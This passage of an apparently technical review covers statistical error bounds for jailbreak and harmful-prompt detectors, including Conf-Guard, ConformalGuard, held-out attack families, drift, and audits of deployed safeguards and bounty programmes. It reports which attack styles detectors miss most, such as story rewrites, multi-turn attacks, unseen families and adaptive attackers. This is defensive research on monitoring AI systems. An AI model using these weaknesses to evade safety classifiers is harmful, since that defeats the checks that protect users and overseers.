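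Qiu and Li then took the prototype detector trained on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three, which gave 12 transfers. Its average accuracy was 72%, compared with 70% for a linear classifier on the same embeddings, and they describe this as greater robustness. The prototype detector had a lower average false-alarm rate than the linear classifier (33% vs. 47%) but a higher average miss rate (26% vs. 17%), so a team worried mainly about misses might prefer the linear classifier.

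The worst transfer was from BeaverTails to WildJailbreak, where the prototype detector missed 58% of the harmful cases, compared with under 5% when trained on WildJailbreak itself. The labels may explain part of the difference, because BeaverTails labels a question together with its answer, while WildJailbreak labels the request alone.

Two other methods from 2026 could suit a smaller team. T3 learns what acceptable prompts look like and flags unusual ones, so it needs no harmful examples for training. A team that uses it can keep all its harmful prompts for computing a held-out error bound. The other method compares each prompt with a fixed list of known jailbreaks and needs no training.

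They also replayed chatbot attacks spread over several messages, counting a conversation as blocked if the detector flagged any turn. The linear classifier, with a cut-off chosen for complete prompts, flagged every conversation, including all the harmless ones. The prototype detector, which read all the user's messages so far, also flagged everything at first. After extra rounds of training, it missed 4% of the harmful conversations and flagged 22% of the harmless ones. Conversations need their own cut-off because each turn adds another chance of a false alarm.

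### Conf-Guard: a cut-off for whole conversations

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, November 2026) extended the conformal threshold to conversations. The system computes a score after each exchange, and a low score means a jailbreak is likely. If the score is at or below the cut-off, the system withholds the model's latest response and ends the conversation.

To set the cut-off, they need n malicious conversations in which someone has labelled the first response that the user should not see.

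1. For each conversation, find the lowest score at any turn up to and including that response. Any cut-off at or above this number would have stopped the conversation in time.
2. Choose γ, the share of malicious conversations to stop. Multiply it by n + 1 and round up to get k.
3. Set the cut-off at the k-th lowest of the n numbers.

With 60 conversations and γ = 90%, k is 55, so the cut-off would have stopped 55 of the 60 in time, provided no numbers tie. The system stops a new malicious conversation in time with probability at least γ. This guarantee holds on average, and γ can't exceed n/(n + 1) unless the system ends every conversation immediately.

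The proof requires the conversations to be exchangeable with one another, but not the turns within them, because each conversation contributes only one number. The turns can therefore depend heavily on each other, as they do when an attacker adapts to each reply.

Zhang and colleagues built their scores from an existing classifier's probability of a jailbreak and the distance between the new response's embedding and its five nearest neighbours in a set of harmless exchanges. Neither measure uses the labelled malicious conversations, so all of them are available for setting the cut-off.

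The system was tested on six datasets from three sources of attacks. In the first source, a Gemini model attacked another Gemini model, and in the second, GPT-4.1 attacked GPT-5. Both attackers used 13 known strategies on ten topics. The third source combined attacks written by human red-teamers with harmless conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats. Each source had a default version and a "high-compliance" version, in which the responding model was instructed to go along with the final malicious request. Language models supplied most of the labels. Three people checked a sample and agreed with 95.5% of the labels on average.

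The guarantee held in all 78 combinations of dataset, classifier and setting, apart from small dips that chance can explain. It also held when Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off using only 5 to 100 malicious conversations. With 60 conversations, the average results were close to those with the full 416.

A single team's result can differ from the average, so Zhang and colleagues redrew each small set 200 times and plotted how much the share of stopped attacks varied. The spread narrowed as the sets grew but soon began to level off. They give no figures for its width, but the table shows what the Beta distribution predicts for γ = 90%, assuming independent conversations and no ties.

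| Malicious conversations used | Average miss rate | Range for 95% of the sets a team might draw |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 6.3% | 0.2% to 21.8% |
| 60 | 9.8% | 3.8% to 18.4% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 4.9% to 16.4% |
| 416 | 9.8% | 7.2% to 12.9% |

Using 60 conversations gives the same average miss rate as using 416, but a team with 60 could easily aim for a miss rate of 10% and get 15%. The experiment may understate how much the miss rate varies, because all 200 redraws came from the same 416 conversations.

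A team can get a high-confidence guarantee by applying the rank rule to the same numbers. To limit the miss rate to 5% with δ = 5%, it would need a cut-off that stops all 60 of its conversations. With 416 conversations, the cut-off could let 13 through.

In the default versions, the guarantee covers the model and the detector together, so an attack counts as stopped if the model refuses the malicious request by itself. On the default human red-team dataset, the best version of Conf-Guard let 17 of 86 attacks succeed while ending 5% of harmless conversations. But only about 44 of the 86 would have succeeded without a detector, so Conf-Guard missed almost 40% of the attacks that the model didn't refuse. If the developer later replaces the model with one that refuses less often, the guarantee no longer applies.

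### The price in harmless conversations

Stopping more attacks also means ending more harmless conversations. The next table shows the share of attacks that still succeeded on the three high-compliance datasets at four rates of ending harmless conversations. The score uses the WildGuard classifier, which gave the best results on all three datasets at the 5% rate.

| Source of attacks | 1% of harmless conversations ended | 5% ended | 10% ended | 15% ended |
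|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human red-teamers | 75.3% | 47.2% | 36.0% | 19.1% |
| Gemini | 22.6% | 12.5% | 10.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.4% |

The results on human attacks are much worse. When the system ended 5% of harmless conversations, nearly half the human attacks got through, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. At that rate, the system was guaranteed to stop only 44.5% of human attacks, compared with 85.5% of Gemini's and 97% of GPT-4.1's. A 95% guarantee against human red-teamers is possible, but it would require ending well over 15% of harmless conversations.

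It isn't clear how much of this is due to the attackers, because the harmless conversations were different too. People wrote the ones in WildChat, and language models wrote the others. Real chats may be more varied, and the detector may rate them as more suspicious.

The conformal step doesn't make a detector better at telling attacks from harmless conversations, so any gain over the original classifier comes from the added distance score. This score reduced the success rate of the human attacks from 62.9% to 47.2% when 5% of harmless conversations were ended. At 10% and 15%, WildGuard alone did equally well.

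Zhang and colleagues took these trade-offs from the test results, but they say a team should fix γ in advance. They also found that the guarantee could fail when the test attacks used strategies missing from the labelled set.

### ConformalGuard: a limit on false alarms

In October 2026, Bista and colleagues used the conformal threshold to limit the opposite error. Their detector, ConformalGuard, screens email for phishing and spam. Its cut-off comes from the ranks of 2,000 legitimate emails, which guarantees that it flags at most a chosen share of legitimate email on average, but the guarantee doesn't cover how many malicious emails it catches.

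The experiments compared the permutation-based method with the usual practice of tuning a cut-off on a separate set of labelled cases. The target was a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Model that scores the emails | False alarms, tuned cut-off | Malicious emails caught, tuned cut-off | False alarms, ConformalGuard | Malicious emails caught, ConformalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on email | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
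| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

ConformalGuard met the target with all three models, but with GPT-4o it missed almost half of the malicious emails because GPT-4o gave only ten different scores to the whole collection. A cut-off can't separate emails with the same score, so the false-alarm rate could be 1.5% or 0.1% but nothing in between. When Bista and colleagues averaged three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers, they got 105 different scores, and the share of malicious emails caught rose to 73% with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

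Ties probably also explain why the tuned cut-off failed with Claude, which used only 11 different scores. Chance is an unlikely cause, because the tuning set contained 1,705 legitimate emails, enough to tell a false-alarm rate of 1% from one of 4%.

A team that asks a language model to rate prompts for harmfulness would have the same difficulty with misses. If several of its harmful prompts tie for the lowest rating, the detector can catch any of them only by blocking everything with that rating, including harmless traffic.

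Bista and colleagues also tried smaller sets of legitimate email with the BERT model. With 100 emails, the false-alarm rate still averaged 0.6%, but it varied between draws with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They recommend using at least 1,000 emails. A team with only 80 harmless prompts can't aim for a false-alarm rate below 1/81, or about 1.2%.

### A permutation bound with 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts

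Conf-Guard and ConformalGuard both need labelled cases that were not used to build the detector. A team that has 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts and wants to train on all 100 could instead use the worst likely assignment bound for ten more prompts from the same evenly split source. Neither Sawtell and colleagues nor Qiu and Li computed this bound for their detectors, but calculation gives a fair idea of what to expect.

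The small linear classifier that Sawtell and colleagues used trains quickly, so testing all the labellings would take about 17 minutes, as estimated earlier. But if the team used the labels to choose among Qwen's 24 layers, every training run has to repeat that choice, and the total time grows to about seven hours.

A nearest-neighbour detector on embeddings needs no retraining, so the team can count leave-one-out errors and apply the hypergeometric formula directly. Suppose that four of the 100 labelled prompts are leave-one-out errors, and that a wrong label on a working prompt causes an error only at that prompt.

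- A labelling under which the detector makes one error in the ten working prompts has five errors in total. At least one of the five falls among the working prompts in 38% of splits, so the labelling survives.
- With two errors among the working prompts, there are six in total. The share of splits with two or more of them on the working side is 9.2%, so this labelling also survives.
- With three, there are seven in total, and the share is 1.6%. The test rejects the labelling at δ = 5%.

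The team can therefore certify at most two errors in ten. The next table gives the result for other numbers of leave-one-out errors.

| Leave-one-out errors among the 100 labelled prompts | Most errors in ten working prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 |
| 20 | 4 |

The last row may be the most realistic for a team that uses an embedding model without training it further. Before Qiu and Li trained theirs further, their prototypes misclassified about 21% of prompts, even with thousands of labelled examples. A bound of 40% is poor when a coin toss would be wrong half the time, but as in the diabetes trials, it is largely due to the small batch.

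Red-team prompts can make the bound much worse if they come in near-identical groups. Suppose five of the ten working prompts are variants of one jailbreak, so that each has another variant as its closest neighbour. A labelling that gives all five the wrong label creates no leave-one-out errors among them, because their labels still match. The test can't reject this labelling, so the bound is at least 50%. Bax's near-neighbour score avoids this problem.

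### When live traffic has a different mix

This team's guarantee applies only to new prompts from a source where half the prompts are harmful. Live traffic has a different proportion of harmful prompts, so the guarantee does not apply there, even if the harmful and harmless prompts are of the same kinds.

For example, a detector that catches every harmful prompt but marks 20% of harmless ones as harmful has an overall error of 10% on the team's mix and 19.8% on traffic that is 1% harmful. If the team treats 100 live prompts as working cases, the correct labelling will often put too many errors among the working cases, and the test will reject that labelling. With a detector fixed in advance, the bound would be false about half the time, although δ is supposed to be 5%.

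Even a true bound may be useless as a limit on misses. In traffic that is 1% harmful, 99.6% of random batches of ten prompts contain at most one harmful request. A detector that passes every prompt therefore makes "at most one error in ten" in 99.6% of batches, even though it misses every harmful request.

The team can repair the test by shuffling within each class, as Vovk ranked cases within a category. For each possible labelling, the team considers only splits that leave the number of harmful prompts on each side unchanged. If live harmful requests are exchangeable with the team's harmful prompts, and likewise for harmless ones, all these splits are equally likely under the correct labelling. The original proof then holds whatever the proportions of harmful and harmless prompts.

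Suppose the team's detector was fixed in advance and catches all 50 labelled harmful prompts. It then marks 10 of 300 live prompts as harmful. The most favourable case for hidden misses is that all ten marked prompts are harmful, along with k others that the detector passed. There are then 60 + k harmful prompts in total, 10 + k of them live. The share of splits that put all k misses on the live side is

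C(10 + k, k) / C(60 + k, k).

This is 11/61, or 18%, for one miss and 3.5% for two. With δ = 5%, the team can state that the detector missed at most one harmful request among the 300. The ordinary test would allow ten errors in a batch of this size even if the mix were right, and all ten could be misses.

This limit on the number of misses is much stronger than the corresponding limit on the miss rate. If only three of the 300 live prompts are harmful and the detector missed one of them, the share is 3/53, or 5.7%, and the team can't reject that labelling. It therefore can't rule out a miss rate of one in three.

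Both limits depend on live attackers writing the same kinds of prompts as the team's red-teamers. If attackers use a trick that appears nowhere among the 50 labelled prompts, the detector could let all their requests through, and the test would still give a limit of at most one miss.

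## Tests on attacks unlike the labelled ones

In practice, later harmful requests often aren't exchangeable with the labelled ones, and shuffling within each class doesn't correct for that.

### How red-team cases stop being exchangeable

Harmful prompts fall into families. A set of 60 might contain six promps from each of ten families. If the next attack belongs to an eleventh family, it isn't exchangeable with those 60 prompts, no matter how carefully the team sampled from the original ten.

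Red-teamers are not a random sample of attackers. A company hires people it can find who agree to its terms, and usually gives them a deadline and a list of topics. The people who later attack the system may have different skills, languages and motives. A kind of attack common among them could be missing from the labelled set, and hiring more red-teamers the same way might never add it.

Finally, once a detector is in place, attackers drop the attacks it blocks and repeat the ones that get through. Suppose a detector misses 2% of attacks in its first month, and half of the attackers it blocked then copy an attack that it missed. In the second month it misses 51%. The team's bound was correct for the first month's attacks, but the attacks have changed while the detector has not. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who in 2025 got past twelve recent defences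 with attacks that adapted to them.

### Holding out kinds of attack

Researchers can imitate a new family of attacks by leaving some kinds of attack out of the labelled set and testing only on those. Zhang and colleagues set Conf-Guard, their cut-off for whole conversations, using 10 of their 13 attack strategies and tested it on the other three. One Gemini model attacked another that had instructions to comply.

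Conf-Guard still stopped at least the guaranteed share of attacks with most of the underlying classifiers, but not with some, including a small one called LlamaPromptGuard 2. Zhang and colleagues plot the results but don't give a figure for the shortfall. They conclude that the method can be quite robust, but they tested only one of the 286 ways to hold out three strategies. The same model also wrote both the labelled and the held-out attacks, so the unseen strategies probably resembled the labelled ones more than a new human attacker's would.

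Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, fine-tuned BERT to detect jailbreaks, holding out one type from training at a time. They used 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts. When every type appeared in training, the detector missed 1.7% of jailbreaks on average. For the five types with enough examples to test, the miss rates on the held-out type were 0%, 0%, 4%, 4% and 8%.

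The 8% figure was for the type least similar in meaning to the others. Three of the other four types belong to one broader group, so when one of them was held out, its close relatives stayed in the training set. The labels may also have made the test too easy. People labelled only some of the jailbreaks by type, and classifiers with an accuracy of just over 80% labelled the rest. If the classifiers misclassified some jailbreaks of a held-out type, the detector was trained on them.

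### Holding out whole datasets

Fomin ran a harder test on a benchmark of 18 public datasets, with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The detector was a linear classifier on a language model's hidden states. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but it fell to 0.912 when Fomin scored each dataset with a classifier trained only on the others. With three other language models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

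An AUROC doesn't give a miss rate, but six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts, so the miss rate on those is one minus the accuracy. The table gives these miss rates for Llama 3.1 8B at a fixed cut-off of 0.5.

| Dataset left out of training | Prompts | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | 1.1% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 9.2% |
| Mosscap | 10,114 | 20.6% |
| LLMail | 9,998 | 28.6% |
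| Yanismiraoui | 1,034 | 44.2% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 57.2% |

AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests, but the miss rate on one is six times the rate on the other. The results also depend heavily on the language model. A classifier on Qwen 3.5 2B missed every prompt in InjecAgent, which was the easiest dataset for the classifier on Llama.

A valid error bound can be misleading when attacks differ from the labelled examples. A classifier whose training data included prompts from the Mosscap dataset missed only 0.5% of 27,728 further ones, which gives a held-out bound below 0.6%. That bound is sound for more prompts from Mosscap, but a classifier that had never seen the dataset missed 20.6% of its prompts. Unfamiliar harmless text can also cause errors, and on the Enron collection of office emails the false-alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

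One likely cause is that the classifiers learned to recognise datasets. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same hidden states with 89% accuracy, and for the eleven datasets with only one class, knowing the dataset reveals the label. But the drop was also large on datasets that mix the two classes. Removing features that Fomin had identified as shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, because other features took their place, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the drop. None of seven standard remedies eliminated the drop, and their effects on the held-out results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

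Some of the misses may come from a badly placed cut-off and not from an inability to tell attacks from ordinary prompts. But a team that has to choose its cut-off before it sees the new attacks can't easily correct for this. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of prompt-injection detectors, describes an evaluation called Gate AI that fixes one cut-off at a low false-alarm rate and checks whether it carries over to a dataset left out of training.

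Hawkins and colleagues held out attack types within the same few collections, while Fomin held out whole sources, including their format and style. Fomin's design seems closer to what a team will face, since live attackers are by definition a new source. Qiu and Li's detector also did much worse on some unfamiliar datasets. But Fomin warns that the results could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for a given deployment, and they don't measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

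### Shuffling whole families

If a team's ten attack families are a fair sample of those attackers use, the team can still get a guarantee for a new family, but it has to shuffle whole families instead of individual prompts.

Shuffling prompts can understate the miss rate when prompts in the same family get similar scores. Suppose each of the ten families contributed six prompts, and no two families' scores overlap. With α = 5%, the ordinary conformal threshold is the third-lowest of the 60 scores, which belongs to the lowest-scoring family. The detector therefore misses a new family if that family scores lower than all ten, which has a 1/11 (9.1%) chance of happening, compared with the ordinary guarantee of 4.9%. With 100 prompts from each family, the threshold would be the 50th-lowest of 1,000 scores, still within the lowest-scoring family, and the average miss rate would still be 9.1%.

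Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, correct this with two assumptions. The families must be exchangeable with one another, and so must the prompts within each family. Their own example is a study that samples classrooms in a city and then several children in each, and has to make predictions for a child from a new classroom. For K labelled families, their method gives the p-value

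p = (1 + s₁ + … + s_K) / (K + 1),

where s₁ is the share of the first family's prompts that score no higher than the new prompt, and so on. As before, the detector passes the prompt only if p is at most α.

The proof treats the new prompt as drawn by picking one of the K + 1 families at random and then a random prompt from that family. Every family has the same total weight, split equally among its prompts. The 1 in the formula comes from the new family. Its other prompts are unseen, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which none of them scores higher than this one.

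For ten families of six prompts and α = 20%, the ten shares can add up to at most 1.2, which allows seven prompts below the cut-off. The cut-off is therefore the eighth-lowest score, whereas the ordinary method would use the twelfth-lowest. For α = 10%, the cut-off has to be the lowest of the 60 scores.

With ten families, p can't be smaller than 1/11, so no cut-off is low enough to guarantee an average catch rate above 10/11, or about 91%, for a new family unless the team blocks everything. A different formula wouldn't raise this limit. Suppose the detector scores every prompt in one of 11 families as harmless. That family has a 1 in 11 chance of being the new one, and if it is, nothing in the other ten would reveal the problem, whether each contains six prompts or 6,000.

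The high-confidence guarantee is weaker still. If we draw ten families independently, pick one prompt at random from each, and the classifier misses none of them, the held-out bound is 26%. Lowering the bound to 5% requires 59 families, again with no misses.

The counting rule for worst likely assignment bounds also works with families instead of cases. Suppose a fixed detector makes no errors on ten labelled families, and one new family arrives. That family is the new one in 1/11 of the possible splits, which is above δ = 5%, so the test can't reject a labelling that makes the detector wrong on every case in it. If ten new families arrive instead, the test rules out errors in four or more of them but can't rule out errors in three.

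All these figures depend on counting the attack families correctly. If two of the ten families are variants of one idea, the team has only nine. A team that later labels a few prompts from the new family can improve on these figures, and *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) develops a method for using those prompts.

### Two bounds for limited drift

Another approach is to allow the attacks to change by a limited amount. If P is the distribution from which the team sampled harmful requests, Q is the distribution of later harmful requests, and A is the set of requests that the detector misses, then the old miss rate is P(A) and the new one is Q(A).

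The total variation distance between P and Q, written ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of requests. Since A is one such set,

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + ε.

The other bound limits how much more common any single attack can become. Suppose no request is more than Γ times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up the probabilities of the requests in A gives

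new miss rate ≤ Γ × old miss rate.

The table is for a team with 60 independently drawn harmful cases. The middle column starts from an average guarantee, with the cut-off set at the lowest of the 60 scores. The last column starts from the held-out bound at δ = 5%, for a detector that was fixed in advance and catches all 60.

| Allowed drift | Average miss rate, at most | High-confidence bound on the miss rate |
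|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| ε = 5% | 6.6% | 9.9% |
| ε = 20% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Γ = 2 | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Γ = 5 | 8.2% | 24.4% |
| Γ = 10 | 16.4% | 48.7% |

If both ε and Γ are known, the team can use the smaller of the two error bounds. Suppose an old family grows from 10% to 20% of attacks while the others shrink in proportion. Then ε is 10% and Γ is 2, and the high-confidence bound is 14.9% using ε and 9.7% using Γ. If instead a new family makes up 10% of attacks and the old ones shrink in proportion, ε is still 10% but Γ is infinite, so only the 14.9% bound is usable.

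Neither formula can be improved without knowing more about the attacks, because attackers who move a share ε of their attempts from requests the detector catches to requests it misses raise the miss rate by exactly ε. A sensible attacker would try to do this, so a team shouldn't expect the drift to be harmless on average.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version of the additive bound, in which every labelled case may come from a different distribution. They also show that the bound weakens only when the distribution of the scores changes. If attackers switch to another language but the detector's scores keep the same distribution, the bound stays the same.

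### Weighting the labelled cases

Barber and colleagues use their result to justify giving less weight to cases that are probably out of date. Each labelled case gets a weight between 0 and 1, fixed in advance, and the new case gets a weight of 1. The p-value becomes

p = (1 + total weight of the labelled harmful cases that score no higher) / (1 + total weight of all labelled harmful cases).

If the cases are independent, the average miss rate is then at most α plus twice the weighted average distance between each labelled case's distribution and the new case's distribution. This average includes the new case itself, with a distance of zero.

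Suppose a team has 60 harmful prompts, of which 20 are current and 40 are a year old, and the distribution of the old prompts is at distance ε from that of current attacks. If the team weights all 60 equally and puts the cut-off at the lowest score, the average miss rate is at most 1/61 + (40/61) × 2ε. If it gives the old prompts no weight, the limit is 1/21, or 4.8%. Keeping the old prompts gives a lower limit only if ε is below about 2.4%.

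The weights worked well when Barber and colleagues tested them on data about electricity transfers between two Australian states, which had drifted over two and a half years. Ordinary conformal intervals, designed to contain the true value 90% of the time, contained it 85.2% of the time, and weighted intervals 89.0%. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, the ordinary intervals contained the true value 89.9% of the time. The experiment used 3,444 records, many more than a small red-team set could offer, and no attacker caused the drift.

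If the team knows exactly how the attacks have changed, it can correct for the change instead of allowing for it. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a method in which each prompt's weight is its likelihood ratio, its probability under Q divided by its probability under P. The new prompt's ratio replaces the 1 in both parts of the formula. After the shift, the n + 1 harmful prompts are no longer equally likely to be the new one. Their chances are proportional to their likelihood ratios, so counting by weight restores the average guarantee.

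One test of weighting used 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% of the time after one. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8% after the shift, but the results varied more between trials because the weighted sample was effectively smaller. A common estimate of the effective size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

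This loss is serious for a small set. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate the method with two groups whose frequencies change, and attack families can change in the same way. Suppose 54 of 60 labelled prompts come from a family that made up 90% of attacks, and the other six come from a family that made up 10%. Each family now makes up half. Prompts from the first family get a weight of 0.56 and those from the second get 5, which reduces the effective sample size from 60 to about 22. The smallest possible p-value for a new prompt from the second family is 5/65, or 7.7%. Because this is above α = 5%, the detector would have to block everything that looks like that family.

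There are also high-confidence versions of the guarantee. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) shows that how much these guarantees weaken depends on how uneven the ratios are overall and on their average among the share α of new cases where they are highest, not just on the largest ratio. A few extremely rare prompts with very large ratios therefore need not make the guarantee useless.

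An unseen attack family breaks the guarantee. A request that was impossible under P, the distribution of the labelled cases, has no finite ratio, and no labelled case can stand in for it. *KMM-CP* (2026), a practical method for estimating the weights, makes the usual assumption that new cases appear only where labelled ones could have. Barber and colleagues note that if the new case comes from a distribution that bears no resemblance to the labelled data, no method can guarantee anything without further assumptions.

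### Why the labelled set cannot reveal the drift

The 60 labelled prompts all come from P, so they contain no information about how Q differs from P. Suppose one family makes up 0.1% of attacks when the team collects its prompts. There is a 94% chance that none of the 60 prompts belongs to it. If that family later grows to half of all attacks, Γ is 500 and ε is about 50%.

Unlabelled traffic is of only limited help in estimating the likelihood ratio. In the noise experiment, Tibshirani and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell the old inputs from the new ones, which worked well with five measurements per case. But for the miss rate, the team needs the ratio among harmful requests only. It would first have to find those requests in traffic that is mostly harmless, and the harmful requests that the detector misses are the hardest to find.

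Measuring the drift takes as many labels as measuring the miss rate itself to the same precision. Suppose the team labels 299 recent harmful requests drawn at random. If none comes from a new family, the share of attacks from new families is at most 1.0%, with δ = 5%. If the detector catches all 299, the held-out bound on the current miss rate is also 1.0%, with no need for ε.

So ε and Γ have to come from judgement. The formulas can still be used in reverse, to work out how much drift is possible before a claim becomes false. If a team needs the miss rate to be below 20% and its held-out bound is 4.9%, it can tolerate an ε of about 15% or a Γ of about 4. Someone who knows the attackers can then judge whether the drift is likely to stay within those limits.

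### Choosing red-teamers at random

Zhang and colleagues reply that exchangeability is easier to get than it seems. If a developer draws each attacker at random from a fixed pool and asks her to jailbreak the model as best she can, the resulting conversations are exchangeable, as Conf-Guard's guarantee requires. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could do this by hiring randomly chosen red-teaming groups.

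The argument holds for the next attacker drawn from the same pool and working under the same conditions. It doesn't cover people outside the pool, such as criminals who would never sign up. If red-teaming firms are chosen at random from a list, the guarantee covers only the firms on that list.

The draw also has to be separate for each conversation. If six red-teamers each hold ten conversations, each person's conversations form a family, and the highest average catch rate the developer can promise for a seventh red-teamer is 6/7, or 86%.

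Repeated attempts are another difficulty, because the guarantee covers only one conversation. An attacker with a 5% chance of success in each of 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker whose conversation was cut off can learn from it and start again. Conversations that the developer collected before installing the detector don't reflect this learning.

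A developer can account for some of attackers' adaptation to the detector by sampling people rather than attacks. Suppose it draws 60 red-teamers independently from a large pool and gives each a week against the finished detector, with its cut-off already fixed. If none of them gets through, the held-out bound on the share of people in the pool who would succeed within a week is 4.9%. This covers anyone in the pool who adapts to the detector during that week, but not attackers who take longer or who start from a method published since the test.

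## Audits and operating records: miss rates, label errors and rare harmful requests

Many of the bounds so far are for a detector that caught every labelled harmful case. Few detectors come close to that in larger audits.

### Error rates in public audits

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four open detectors on six public benchmarks, with about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each. The table gives the average error rates.

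| Detector | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 13.1% |
| Aegis 7B | 16.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 34.5% | 4.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50.2% | 3.8% |

WildGuard and Aegis had an advantage because their training data overlapped with the benchmarks that share their names. ShieldGemma was at a disadvantage because its policy covers only four types of harm. It missed most of the harmful items in BeaverTails, which covers 14 types.

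*CorrectGuard* also reports miss rates for three other detectors on its 13 datasets: 59% for Granite Guardian, 49% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 46% for Qwen3Guard, with false-alarm rates of 6% to 10%. Several datasets consist of prompt injections or attempts to extract hidden information, which may be harder for these detectors than openly harmful requests.

A red team's set of 20 harmful prompts is enough to expose error rates this high, but it is much less reliable for certifying a good detector. A detector that misses 34.5% of harmful prompts has about a one in 5,000 chance of catching all 20. It would more typically miss seven, which gives a held-out bound of 56%. A detector that misses 10.9% would catch all 20 about one time in ten, and only then could the team claim its best possible bound of 13.9%.

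Hu also tested general-purpose language models, asking each to choose option A to flag an item or option B to leave it unflagged. When Hu swapped the letters, one model, OLMo 2 7B, missed 2% instead of 80% on a set of moral judgements, but its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The instructions are part of such a detector, so a team that edits them needs a new error bound.

### Figures for deployed detectors

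*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden states. The work informed the probes that Google has deployed. The next table gives results for the probe selected for further experiments.

| Test prompts | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% false alarms |
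| Harmless questions about cybersecurity | 6.7% false alarms |
| Attacks with known jailbreak techniques added | 2.4% missed |
| Short, direct attacks | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% missed |
| Attacks that a Gemini model rewrote as stories | 42.5% missed |

The false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts is low partly because Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on these prompts ten times as heavily as misses when they set the cut-off.

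The 2.4% figure is less precise than a sample of 17,108 prompts would suggest, because the prompts are not independent. The researchers made them by applying a list of jailbreak techniques to one set of attacks, so they fall into groups of related prompts. The held-out formula would give a bound of about 2.6%, but it assumes independent draws.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successors to the company's 2025 detectors, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers could earn up to $35,000 for a method that worked on all eight target questions. The paper counts a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

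| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 system | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads prompt and response together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier that refers suspicious cases to a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

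The paper describes the final system as the most robust of the four, based on its rate of vulnerabilities per query. That rate comes from a single vulnerability, and a permutation test shows how weak this evidence is. Suppose the final system and the rebuilt one were equally easy to break, and every query were equally likely to reveal a vulnerability. If we shuffle their combined 14 vulnerabilities among their 893,000 queries, the final system gets one or none in 15% of shuffles. The evidence is probably even weaker, because attackers build on their earlier queries, and the questions and rewards changed between campaigns.

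In an estimated 1,736 hours of red-teaming, nobody found a method that worked against the final system on all eight questions. Nobody found one for the third system during its bounty programme either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. An error bound calculated from the bounty programme's results would not have covered those experts' attacks.

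Most public data on newer detectors covers how often they intervene. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it said that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately diverted almost all biology queries to a less capable model at launch. In tests, a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but gives no miss rate.

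### Wrong labels

All these error rates depend on the labels. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) describes JailbreakBench, a benchmark that compared automated judges with human labels on 300 examples. One judge marked 26.8% of the harmless examples as harmful. If 3% of a team's responses are harmful and a judge with that error rate catches them all, about nine in ten of its "harmful" labels will be wrong.

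Human annotators also disagree. Mishra and colleagues had two annotators label the same set of responses, and the first marked 161 as harmful while the second marked 103. A detector that agreed perfectly with the second annotator would miss at least 58 of the first's 161 harmful cases, or 36%.

Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 25 items from each of six benchmarks. On the Aegis dataset, one model disagreed with the original labels on about four of the 25 items and the other on about five, but the models disagreed with each other on only about one. This suggests that some original labels are wrong or that the policy behind them is unclear, though the two models may also share mistakes. Kramár and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain some of their probes' errors.

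Even two wrong labels can matter in a small set. Suppose a team has 50 prompts labelled harmful, and its detector makes no real errors except those listed in the table. The bounds are for δ = 5%.

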